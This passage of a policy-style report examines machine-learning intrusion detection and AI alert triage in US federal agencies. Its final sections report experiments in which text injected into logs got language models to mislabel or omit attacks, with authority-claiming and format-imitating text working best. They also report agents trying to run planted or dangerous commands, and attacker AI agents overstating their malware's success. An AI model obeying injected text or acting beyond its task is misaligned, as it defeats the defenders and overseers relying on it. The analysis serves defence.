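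*Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (2024), the guidance that CISA and its partners published alongside the advisory, recommends that organisations keep detailed logs in a central place, establish what normal activity looks like, and use automation such as machine learning to compare new activity with it. The advice is sensible, but the guidance gives no detection rate. The advisory also doesn't establish how many victims had learned detectors, so the five years of undetected access are evidence that the method hides intruders well, but they don't show how often machine learning misses it.

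### The malware-testing group of June 2026

The June 2026 case in which attackers used AI agents to refine ways past security products complicates the argument that evasion is impractical. GAO relied on industry reporting and doesn't name the investigators, but the details match a case that the security company Sophos disclosed on 2 June, described in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026).

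Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an operation that the company found in May, running inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents were writing malicious software and testing it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. They produced nearly 80 components that used more than 70 evasion techniques. The attackers behind the operation later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

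The agents reported that their components became almost universally effective. Sophos found that the test records did not clearly support this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*. People still reviewed the work at every stage, and the finished software contained no AI. The investigation began because Sophos's product had raised alerts about files in the attackers' test folder. Sophos sells one of the products under attack, so it has an interest in playing down the results, but it did publish the attackers' claims.

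The case supports part of Apruzzese and colleagues' argument. The attackers used published research and repeated trials, and did not need gradients. Sophos (2026) described their techniques as familiar but the speed of development and testing as "materially different".

If AI agents can cheaply run hundreds of trials, evasion no longer requires many hours of an expert's time, which weakens the argument that it is expensive. The argument that attackers can't query a detector also applies poorly to commercial products, which many federal agencies rely on, because an attacker can obtain a copy and test against it in private. A detector that an agency has trained on its own traffic is harder to copy, so local training improves security as well as accuracy.

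This case may not generalise far, because the products protect individual computers, whereas the robustness studies concern network traffic, where an attacker would also have to reproduce the target's normal activity. Faster development does not guarantee success either. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reported that Palo Alto Networks' research team examined 405 samples of malicious software with links to AI and found that only 12, or 3 per cent, had reached computers in real use. That count may leave out software that nobody noticed, and even a low success rate can be enough if each attempt costs almost nothing.

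Attackers who find weak logins, like those who broke into more than 600 firewalls, don't need to deceive a detector. Evasion becomes more worthwhile as agencies close these easy routes, so agencies with good basic security have more reason to worry about it.

### What defences can promise

According to NIST, no current defence fully protects a machine learning system from deliberate deception. In the March 2025 edition of its guide to such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues identify the three defences against evasion that have held up best. Developers can train a model on altered examples, as Alatawi did, average its decisions over many randomly disturbed copies of each input, or prove mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter a decision. The first two tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and proofs require too much computation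 for many large models. NIST also considers defences against poisoning, such as screening training data, to be partial.

Any loss of accuracy is a serious problem for an intrusion detector. On the example network, a defence that raised the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would add 10,000 false alerts a day. With that defence, an agency that faces a few evasion attempts a year might well catch fewer attacks overall, because its analysts would spend more time on false alarms.

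Adding a detector that uses different data is often a better investment. An attacker who has disguised a network connection still has to do something on the computer at the other end, where a second detector may notice it. If a network detector and a detector on the computer each miss half of the disguised attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter get past both. Alatawi's voting models shared too many weaknesses to achieve this, but they all examined the same network records.

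Detectors that use language models need separate protection because attackers can also try prompt injection, where they place text in the data so that the model treats it as an instruction.

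## Whether people can act on what the detectors report

In May 2026, security software at DHS raised alerts about intruders in the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN), and analysts twice dismissed the alerts as false positives. But intruders had broken into the network, which police forces, government agencies and private companies have used for more than two decades to share intelligence, plan security for large events and respond to emergencies. HSIN was supporting security at the FIFA World Cup, and its information was "highly sensitive", though unclassified, according to *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Breach of DHS Information-Sharing Network* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

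Analysts twice ruled alerts about an intrusion into a DHS network false positives in May, and DHS declared a breach on 4 June, up to 20 days after the first alert. TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*, which cites an internal DHS account, says the alerts began as early as 15 May. *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives mid-to-late May. The intruders altered files on the servers, ran malicious code through a legitimate web-server program, installed hidden ways back in and stole files containing credentials. They also deleted logs, which made them harder to identify. Investigators had not established whether the intruders copied any of the network's information.

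DHS confirmed on 2 July that it was investigating a cyber breach (Satter, 2026, *US Department of Homeland Security says it is probing a cyber breach*). GAO is due to examine the case, and a person familiar with the review expects it to point out that DHS was slow to tell Congress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*).

No public source shows that machine learning produced these alerts or dismissed them. TechRadar refers only to "automated systems" and analysts, and does not explain the analysts' decision. They may have been overloaded, or looked carefully and found a plausible harmless explanation. TechRadar mentions staff cuts at DHS, but nobody has shown that the cuts caused the mistake.

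The time until an alert appears, *d* in the earlier formula for how long a defence takes, was much shorter here than in the OPM or SolarWinds breaches. Most of the known delay came from the investigation, *i*, because analysts reached the wrong answer twice. A better detector might have raised a clearer alert, but somebody would still have had to believe it. Alerts can also fail because nobody responds. According to a researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), CISA left nine automated warnings about its own exposed credentials unanswered.

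### Why analysts dismiss real alerts

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and accuracy in analysts who receive more alerts than they can examine. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes it to a combination of many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure. The overload can be measured by the "uninvestigated rate", which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. HSIN's alerts would have scored well on this measure because analysts did make decisions about them.

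For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked analysts about their work, surveying 20 people and then interviewing 21 from seven security operations centres, mostly in the UK, some of which served governments. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four didn't. Those who reported more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts. Even if 20 analysts each worked an eight-hour shift every day and divided 100,000 alerts equally, each would have less than six seconds per alert.

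The 99 per cent in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate, and most of the alarms it counts were benign triggers like those in Yang and colleagues' records. One centre's customer sold a type of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because it also caught real attacks. In another case, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. The networking team, who sat next to them, didn't know about it either.

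These alarms are hard to dismiss safely without local knowledge, which may be especially hard for government analysts to get. One interviewee had to check each tool's logs separately because the public body involved had no SIEM system. Another said that a customer's network diagrams may be classified, so an analyst who needs them to judge an alarm may never see them.

Alahmadi and colleagues also described how some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which encourages quick dismissals. Analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks often report anything doubtful instead, because they fear fines or looking incompetent, and their customers then receive the excess alarms.

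The study can't show how common alert fatigue is, because the sample was small and senior managers chose whom to invite. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises partly because some analysts count benign triggers as false positives and others don't.

Controlled experiments on security analysts are rare. *Cry Wolf* (2020) introduced software for running such experiments and a set of real alarms from a university. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. Both conditions are normal in intrusion detection.

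For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a real security problem in 83 per cent of cases, but they could rarely give a correct reason. If they recorded their decisions without sound reasons, a colleague who saw the next alarm would have little way to check the earlier decision. Twelve people from one centre are too few to establish a general error rate, but AI triage should still be compared with analysts who make mistakes.

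### The labour behind ten thousand false alerts

The detector in the earlier example produces about 10,000 false alerts and 99 real ones a day. If analysts spend five minutes on each false alert, those alerts alone take 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour shifts, every day including weekends. An agency whose staff each work 220 days a year would need about 173 analysts for this one detector.

Erbacher applied typical false alarm rates to 2011 traffic volumes and calculated a far larger figure, more than 37,000 analysts on each shift. That calculation treats each packet, a small unit of network data, as a separate event to judge. Most tools group packets into connections, so the figure is more useful as a warning about scale than as a staffing estimate.

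Suppose the agency has 20 analysts on duty each day. They have 160 hours between them, so they could spend a little under a minute on every alert. Or they could spend five minutes each on 1,920 alerts and leave 8,179 unread. If they chose those alerts at random, they would examine only about 19 of the 99 real ones.

Analysts often respond by narrowing the rules that cause the most false alarms. For example, the furniture seller's monitoring centre might stop the rule from checking the page where customers place orders. An attack through that page would then raise no alert, even years after the shop stopped selling drop tables. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An agency that rejects AI triage as too risky may therefore already be missing attacks because of exceptions that nobody has reviewed.

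### What a filter saves and what it hides

Supporters of AI triage propose that software close most false alerts before anyone reads them. Such a filter might, for example, close 95 per cent of false alerts but also 10 per cent of real ones.

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for analysts | 89 | 500 | 589 |
| Closed by the filter | 10 | 9,500 | 9,510 |

The analysts' workload falls from about 105 shifts a day to six. Precision rises from 1 to 15 per cent, so about one alert in seven is real.

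But the 9,510 closed alerts now include about ten real ones, and nobody reads closed alerts because the filter exists to spare people that work. If each real alert came from a separate attack, ten attacks a day would continue unnoticed. Even if one attack raises several alerts, the filter may make the same mistake on each, as the DHS analysts did.

The filter's value depends on what the agency would do without it. The next table assumes that analysts recognise 83 per cent of the real alerts they examine. That figure is the overall accuracy in a small experiment by Moosmann and colleagues.

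| | Shifts a day | Real alerts examined | Real alerts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough analysts to read everything | 105 | 99 | 82 |
| 20 analysts reading a random selection | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| The filter, with analysts reading what it leaves | 6 | 89 | 74 |

The filter is a huge improvement for the understaffed agency, even though it hides ten real alerts. An agency with enough analysts to read every alert would save 99 shifts a day by using the filter but miss eight more real alerts. Few agencies could afford that many analysts, so the case for AI triage is strong if the filter performs this well.

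Suppliers can hide this filter's main weakness by reporting that 99.9 per cent of the alerts it closes are false. A program that closed every alert would score 99 per cent on the same measure, because nearly all alerts are false. A buyer should ask what share of alerts about real attacks the filter closes.

### How language models have performed at triage

In the best detailed test so far, by Tsegai and colleagues, five common agent designs wrongly closed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the attack alerts. At the lower rate, the filter in the example would hide about 40 real alerts a day instead of ten. The improved design, which wrongly closed 3.1 per cent, would hide about three.

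More computation did not produce better triage. The best of the five designs made a single quick pass and processed about 5,100 tokens (pieces of text) per alert, while the worst re-examined its own conclusions and processed 33,400. Sending analysts fewer alerts was also a poor sign of quality. The design that escalated the fewest alerts, 8.5 per cent, missed 54.2 per cent of the attack alerts.

The agents' most worrying fault may be how they handle empty searches. Across all five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4 per cent) came from the attack. Attack alerts made up 18 per cent of the whole sample, so these closures were no more accurate than closing alerts at random.

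An intruder could make this fault worse by deleting logs, as the HSIN intruders did. The experiment didn't directly measure the effect of missing logs, because its agents found nothing as a result of the searches they chose. But an agent that takes an empty search as a sign of innocence will probably make the same mistake when an intruder has deleted the evidence.

The five designs often missed different attacks, which suggests that combining them could help. The best single design caught 60 per cent of the 225 attack alerts, while at least one of the five escalated 199, or 88 per cent. But if an agency sent analysts every alert that any of the five escalated, 143 would be false alerts, and analysts would have to check 27 per cent of all alerts. The improved design caught more attacks than this combination and required analysts to check 18 per cent.

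These main results came from GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so current models may do better. But the agents' design seems to have mattered more than the size of the model. With the improved design, Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, had an F1 score of 0.952, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 0.958. An agency could run a model of that size on its own computers and keep sensitive logs in-house.

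No analysts took part, so the experiment does not show how much working time the agents would save or whether people would catch their errors. At five minutes per alert, reading all 1,247 alerts would take 104 hours, and reading only the 230 that the improved design escalated would take 19 hours. The 85-hour saving assumes that analysts never reopen a closed alert and trust the agents' work enough not to repeat it.

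Other systems, such as AACT, learn to imitate analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate serious ones. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own team of triage agents, reports that AACT and a similar system reduced workloads substantially while missing few real alerts. Such systems can learn local facts that no supplier knows, such as which customer sells drop tables, but they may also learn the analysts' mistakes. Until 4 June, a system trained on DHS's records would have treated the HSIN alerts as examples of harmless activity. If it had also been tested on those records, dismissing the alerts would have raised its score.

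*CORTEX* also notes that companies selling triage agents advertise large gains in speed. These claims, like CISA officials' praise for faster triage, are hard to interpret without error rates, because an agent can close alerts quickly without investigating them.

Software can also rank alerts and leave the decisions to people. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five ranking methods on eight sets of alerts. The three that placed real alerts above false ones gave priority to alerts with a high severity rating, to places where many alerts built up within a short time, and to places where several types of alert appeared together. Ranking alerts by how rare their type was, or by whether they recurred at regular intervals, did not do significantly better than chance. The result on rarity supports Sommer and Paxson's warning that unusual activity is often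 harmless.

Ranking alerts is safer than closing them if analysts sometimes work further down the list, but an alert that always stays at the bottom is effectively closed. The study measured the order of the alerts and assumed that analysts benefit from reviewing fewer false ones. It is not yet known whether analysts use the saved time to catch more attacks.

### When people trust the machine too much or too little

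Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on a monitoring task. Those with it missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

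Both mistakes have close equivalents in a security operations centre. An analyst who relies on a filter may stop looking for attacks it hasn't flagged, and one who reads an agent's confident explanation may approve a wrong verdict. The flying experiment didn't test security analysts, who usually have more time than someone flying an aircraft, and there are too few experiments on security work to say how large the effect is there. But Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts could seldom justify even their correct decisions. This is concerning because someone who can't explain what makes an alarm harmless will find it hard to spot an error in a machine's fluent explanation.

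Analysts can also trust a tool too little. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of payment card data from the US retailer Target. A detection tool that Target had bought for $1.6 million flagged the malicious software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security operations centres avoid automated decisions that might disrupt business, because they have learned from false alarms not to trust their tools.

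An agency that introduces AI triage may therefore replace one problem with the other. Analysts learn to doubt alerts when 99 of every 100 are false, but they may stop questioning the filter's decisions after it has closed thousands of alerts correctly.

Requiring a person to approve every closure would not solve this in the example. Approvers would see 9,510 proposed closures a day, of which about ten would be wrong (one in 951). Real attacks would be more than nine times rarer among these than among the original alerts, and people already perform badly when real events are rare. At one minute each, the checks would take about 20 shifts a day, so the agency would lose much of the saving in return for a weak safeguard.

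A second opinion is probably more useful if the reviewer forms it independently. In Tsegai and colleagues' improved design, the agent that challenged a verdict did not see the reasoning behind it. The agent that judged the dispute corrected 31 wrong decisions and reversed no right ones, whereas agents that reviewed their own reasoning often made things worse. People may behave differently from software, but an agency could easily try a similar arrangement by asking a second analyst to record a verdict before seeing the first. TechRadar's account doesn't show whether the person who made the second HSIN ruling knew about the first.

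### Conditions under which triage helps

The filter is most useful to an agency that already leaves many alerts unread, but only if someone keeps checking how many alerts about real attacks it closes. Analysts can do this by investigating a random sample of closed alerts as they would unfiltered ones. In the example, one analyst could check about 100 closed alerts a day, roughly 1 per cent of them, and would find a wrongly closed one every nine or ten days on average.

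Such a sample would catch very few of the hidden attacks, but it would let the agency estimate how many there are. After 100 days, the analyst would have found about ten of them. If the filter deteriorated until it closed 40 per cent of real alerts, the analyst would start finding about four every ten days, and the agency should notice the change within a few weeks. The method works only if the analyst investigates more thoroughly than the filter did, because an analyst who glances at the filter's explanation and agrees with it will report that everything is fine.

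Analysts can also check more of the closures that are most likely to be wrong. The results for empty searches suggest starting with alerts that an agent closed without finding any records. Repeated alerts about the same system also deserve more attention, since a build-up of alerts was one sign of a real attack in the ranking study. An agency could require a different, more experienced analyst to handle any new alert on a system where someone has recently dismissed one. That rule needs no machine learning, and it would have given HSIN's second alert a better chance of being handled correctly.

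Managers can test analysts and software together by planting artificial attacks among the alerts. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes this method and describes an experiment with two versions of a security operations centre, one of which showed analysts fewer irrelevant alerts. The researchers expected analysts in that version to identify attacks more accurately, but to be no better at investigating the attacks they found. An agency could use this method to compare how its analysts perform before and after it installs a filter, although staff who know about the test may be unusually attentive.

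Software that judges alerts also needs the local facts that analysts lack. An agent that can read records of planned changes can recognise a new security tool as harmless, but only if somebody has recorded the change. Letting an agent see classified network diagrams would help it judge alerts, but anyone who took control of the agent could see them too.

Finally, somebody must be able to act on the alerts that remain. An analyst at a monitoring company told Alahmadi and colleagues that the company could only notify customers, because it had no authority to shut down their communications. For those customers, better triage would only make the notification arrive sooner.

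## When the defence itself becomes a way in or a cause of failure

A defensive tool can make a network less safe if an attacker takes it over or if it breaks the computers it should protect, whereas a detector that only misses an attack leaves the network about as safe as it was without the detector. The most damaging public case involved an ordinary software update. GAO has also warned that generative AI can expand the attack surface, and experiments with language models support that warning.

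Defensive tools need unusual powers to work. Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon, which protects individual computers, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that from there Falcon can see programs start and files change across the computer, and can block malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

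These tools also read data that attackers supply, since a log records whatever usernames and web addresses a stranger sends. Some act without human approval. Most take their updates from a single supplier, which can change the software on all its customers' computers at once. Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024) note in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* that CrowdStrike can reconfigure its Falcon software remotely in real time. Each of these features helps defenders move quickly, so the remedies usually slow them down.

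### Flaws and lost keys at the defender

In January 2024, an intruder broke into two of CISA's own systems through flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff reach an organisation's network from outside. Such a product has to be reachable from the internet, and a flaw in it can give a stranger access meant only for staff.

On 19 January CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with the flaws, and it later said that it had rapidly followed its own order. Yet CISA (2024) told the people affected that the intrusion lasted from 23 to 26 January. A security researcher and one of CISA's suppliers alerted the agency, according to official correspondence that Senator Charles Grassley (2025) published. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reported that CISA then took both systems offline.

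Both systems existed to help protect other organisations. The Chemical Security Assessment Tool held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. It also held personal details of 506,191 people whom the plants had submitted for checks against databases that include the terrorist watch list. CISA Gateway held information about critical infrastructure.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any of this, but DHS told Congress that CISA could not rule it out with much confidence because it had "limited visibility" inside the old chemical system. CISA had encrypted the personal records but kept copies of the keys in the same environment, though it believed the intruder could not have seen them. DHS did not classify the break-in as a major incident until 25 March, and CISA wrote to the people affected on 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion.

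The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account, tool and system only the access it needs. Here it would have meant limiting what could be reached through the remote-access product. CISA could also have held less data. The personal records concerned people who sought access to chemical plants up to July 2023, and if CISA no longer needed them six months later, deleting them would have protected those people without slowing anything. Holding less data is harder with a central learned detector, because it usually improves with more data. An intruder could also use a store of many agencies' logs to learn how their networks are connected.

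A contractor with administrative access to CISA's code later exposed the agency's passwords on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The contractor created a public folder for CISA files in November 2025 and had switched off GitHub's protection against publishing passwords. The folder grew to 844 megabytes and included administrative keys to three servers in Amazon's cloud for government, along with usernames and passwords for dozens of internal systems. It stayed public for almost six months, until KrebsOnSecurity notified CISA on 15 May 2026.

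CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the Amazon keys. On 20 May, Dylan Ayrey, who created a tool for finding leaked keys, reported that another key still worked. It gave full access to the code that CISA's IT organisation kept on GitHub. Ayrey said anyone with the key could have read the code and hijacked the automated process that builds and installs software.

CISA's review, reprinted in HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident*, concluded from its logs that nobody had used the credentials outside CISA's environments and that no customer or mission data had leaked. Ayrey thought criminals or foreign governments had probably noticed the folder, because they watch GitHub's public feed for keys. Both could be right, because somebody may have copied the keys without using them.

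A stolen key of this kind is especially dangerous if it gives access to the systems where a government builds its defensive software. An attacker who altered a detector before an agency distributed it could spread hostile code, as the SolarWinds attackers did, and train the detector to ignore the attacker's own traffic. There is no sign that this happened at CISA.

If each key had expired after 12 hours, the keys would have been useless to almost anyone who found the folder. But with such short-lived keys, staff have to fetch new ones every day, and an analyst who needs wider access during an attack must wait for someone to grant it. An agency can shorten that wait by preparing emergency accounts and practising with them. CISA had no plan for a leak on GitHub and had to write one during the response. Its keys also took longer to replace because its systems connect to those of many federal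 and industry partners.

CISA has since used the monitoring software on its staff's computers to limit uploads to public code sites. This closes one gap, but it gives the defensive software another power that an attacker could misuse. The limit also can't stop every such leak. Adam Boileau, a security podcaster, doubted that any technology could prevent employees from opening personal accounts and storing sensitive files there.

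### How one update stopped 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was caused by an error in an automated update, not a machine learning error. New versions of its Falcon software, which include the machine learning models, go through extensive testing and a staged release, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. At the time, CrowdStrike also sent small files of detection rules to all customers at once, so that Falcon could keep up with new attacks. The faulty update was one of these files, whose rules CrowdStrike calls "separate and distinct" from its AI.

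Each rule compares values that Falcon collects on the computer with patterns that CrowdStrike's engineers wrote. In February 2024, the company added a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. The table shows what happened after this mistake, with dates from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

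| Date in 2024 | What CrowdStrike did | Why the mistake stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Released the version of Falcon with the new rule type | The test rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never had to read it |
| 5 March | Passed a stress test and sent out the first rule | This rule also accepted anything as the 21st value |
| 8 to 24 April | Sent out three more rules | They did the same |
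| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Sent out two more rules, one of which needed a particular 21st value | The program that checked new rules assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | Withdrew the file | |

Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It had no check to prevent this, so it read memory beyond the end of the list. An ordinary program that made the same mistake would probably have crashed alone, but Falcon was running in the kernel, so Windows crashed too.

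The file was available for 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers but included many at airlines, banks and public services. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Some recovered after several restarts, but people had to repair many of them one by one. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

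CrowdStrike sent out the July rules partly because its earlier rules had worked. But none of those rules had used the 21st value, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work. Operators can gain the same false confidence in a learned detector if it performs well for months on traffic that never includes the case it handles badly.

#### Effects on public services

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions to internet-facing services at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals monitored, or 34 per cent. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and for monitoring babies before birth. About 58 per cent of the hospital services recovered within six hours, but 8 per cent were down for more than two days.

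The researchers could see only the parts of hospitals' systems that were exposed to the internet, so they may have missed failures on internal computers. Some of the disruptions may have been unrelated to the outage, but coincidence can't explain much of the total. One kind of link for exchanging health records failed about six times a day before the outage and 128 times on the day itself.

On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association (2024) said that some hospitals noticed almost nothing, while others had to delay or cancel procedures or send patients elsewhere. Some were affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland could still answer calls but had to work without their usual computer systems. Middletown, Ohio, told residents that its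 emergency number was not receiving calls, and firefighters in Columbus could not get dispatch information in their vehicles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had some problems but reported none that affected its lifesaving work.

So many services failed together partly because they had the same supplier. CrowdStrike's website listed 41 US states as customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024), and its products protected services from emergency call systems to commuter trains. A shared supplier can learn from an attack on one customer and protect the others better, but its mistakes can spread to them in the same way.

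An organisation can reduce its dependence by using two products. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance per year of a failure that stops every computer running it. A call centre with one product then has a 2 per cent chance of losing all its desks at once. If it divides its desks between two products that fail independently, it has about a 4 per cent chance of losing half of them, but only a 0.04 per cent chance that both products fail in the same year. A centre that can manage on half its desks is much safer with two products, but its staff have to learn both, and investigating an intruder who moves between computers running different products takes longer.

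#### Staged updates and what they cost

CrowdStrike added the missing checks within days and now tests every field with particular values. It also began releasing rules in stages and letting customers decide when to receive them.

Suppose the company had first sent the July file to 1 per cent of the affected computers, waited an hour, sent it to another 9 per cent, and waited another hour. The crashes would have been obvious almost immediately, and about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But under this schedule, 90 per cent of computers would receive every new rule two hours late. That delay usually does little harm, but the attackers in the Canadian cloud cases needed less than three hours. A supplier therefore needs a way to skip the stages in an emergency, and someone has to decide when an emergency justifies the risk.

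Releasing updates in stages works best against failures that appear quickly. CrowdStrike expects it to catch sudden rises in false detections as well as crashes, so it would probably catch a retrained detector that had begun to flag a common payroll program as malicious. A detector that had stopped recognising a rare kind of attack would get through, because nothing unusual would happen during the first hour.

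### When the evidence contains instructions

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its data, is a weakness that older detectors don't have. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the weakness may never be completely fixed.

The title refers to an older attack in which people type database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack reliably because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can label some of the text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but this only lowers the chance that the model will follow commands in it.

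An attacker can easily deliver the text to a model used for security, because the model has to read what attackers send. An attacker can create a log entry by probing a public website, without access to the network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned that text in a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors mail to download malicious software.

Attackers have already tried something similar on an AI coding assistant. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) cites a case in which somebody inserted text into an add-on for Amazon's assistant, telling the assistant to delete cloud storage and shut down servers. For security tools, the best evidence comes from experiments.

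#### Changing what the model reports

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, artificial logs that included 120 attacks per test. They added misleading text to the attack entries and asked the model to label each entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of text and four levels of protection. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded, for instance by getting the model to label an attack harmless or leave it out of a summary.

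| Protection | Labels | Summaries | Recommended responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Log contents marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Also with suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Contents marked, and only fixed answers allowed | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

These averages understate the danger, because two of the four kinds of text almost never worked. Blunt orders consistently failed to change how the model labelled entries, while text that claimed authority or imitated the log's format worked much more often. An attacker who used the most effective text for each job would have succeeded in 33 per cent of labels, 38 per cent of summaries and 20 per cent of recommendations, even with the last protection in the table.

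When the model's summaries failed, they usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless. This is worrying because a program that searched for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. Requiring a person's approval is also a weak safeguard if the approver reads only the model's summary. The approver needs to see the original entry, which takes longer.

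An intrusion normally leaves several log entries, which may help defenders. If each of five entries had an independent 33 per cent chance of getting past the model, all five would get past it only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But text that fools the model once will often fool it again, so the real figure is probably much higher. Pandey and Bhujang tested one older, small model on artificial logs, and newer models may do better. However, their attacker could not watch the results and try again, as a patient intruder might.

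Files from outside are also a risk. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that read industrial documents for tasks such as procurement and maintenance planning, and 1,953 of 3,000 injection attempts (65.1 per cent) succeeded. Those models were not security tools, but a defensive agent that reads suppliers' documents would face the same problem.

#### Taking over what the model does

The danger is greater if the model can act. Shah tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and could run commands to fix them. The logs contained planted commands, and the test software intercepted whatever the agents tried to run. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2 per cent of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Rates for the other six models ranged from 8.8 to 53.8 per cent.

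Recognising the attack was not enough to make an agent safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72 per cent of trials, yet in 19 per cent it tried to run some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although the filters detected the same texts outside a log.

When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not fix anything, seven of the eight models ran planted commands in less than 2 per cent of trials. Llama still did so in 30 per cent, because it still had a tool for running commands. Without that tool, an agent can't run planted commands.

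That is the reason for separating reading from acting. David C recommends that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads a stranger's log entries would then have only the stranger's permissions. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the idea's author thought it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Applied strictly, the rule excludes an agent that investigates an alert and then isolates the computer on its own. A less strict design lets one agent read the evidence and choose from a short list of verdicts. A separate program with fixed rules, which never receives the attacker's text, determines what each verdict allows. An attacker who fools the agent can still get an alert closed but can't make the system run a command of their choice. Shah suggests letting agents read freely, requiring a person's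 approval for changes, and blocking the most powerful commands.

This has little downside while the agent only reads, but it adds a person's response time to every change. It also makes the agent somewhat less flexible, since fixed rules cannot cover a response that nobody thought of beforehand. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate advises similar caution and recommends isolating agents so that one can't freely affect others.

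### Cutting off the people the network serves

An automated response can do damage even if nobody has compromised it. Agencies publish very little about how often this happens. The nearest measurement comes from Shah's control test, which gave the agents ten harmless logs, some describing faults that staff had already fixed. Llama tried to run dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in nine of 50. None of the other models did so more than twice.

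These agents were supposed to repair faults, not contain intruders, and the test used a simple pattern search to classify commands as dangerous. The test is still a useful warning that an agent may act on an old note in a log as if it were a new request. None of the eight models ran a dangerous command on the harmless logs when told only to report.

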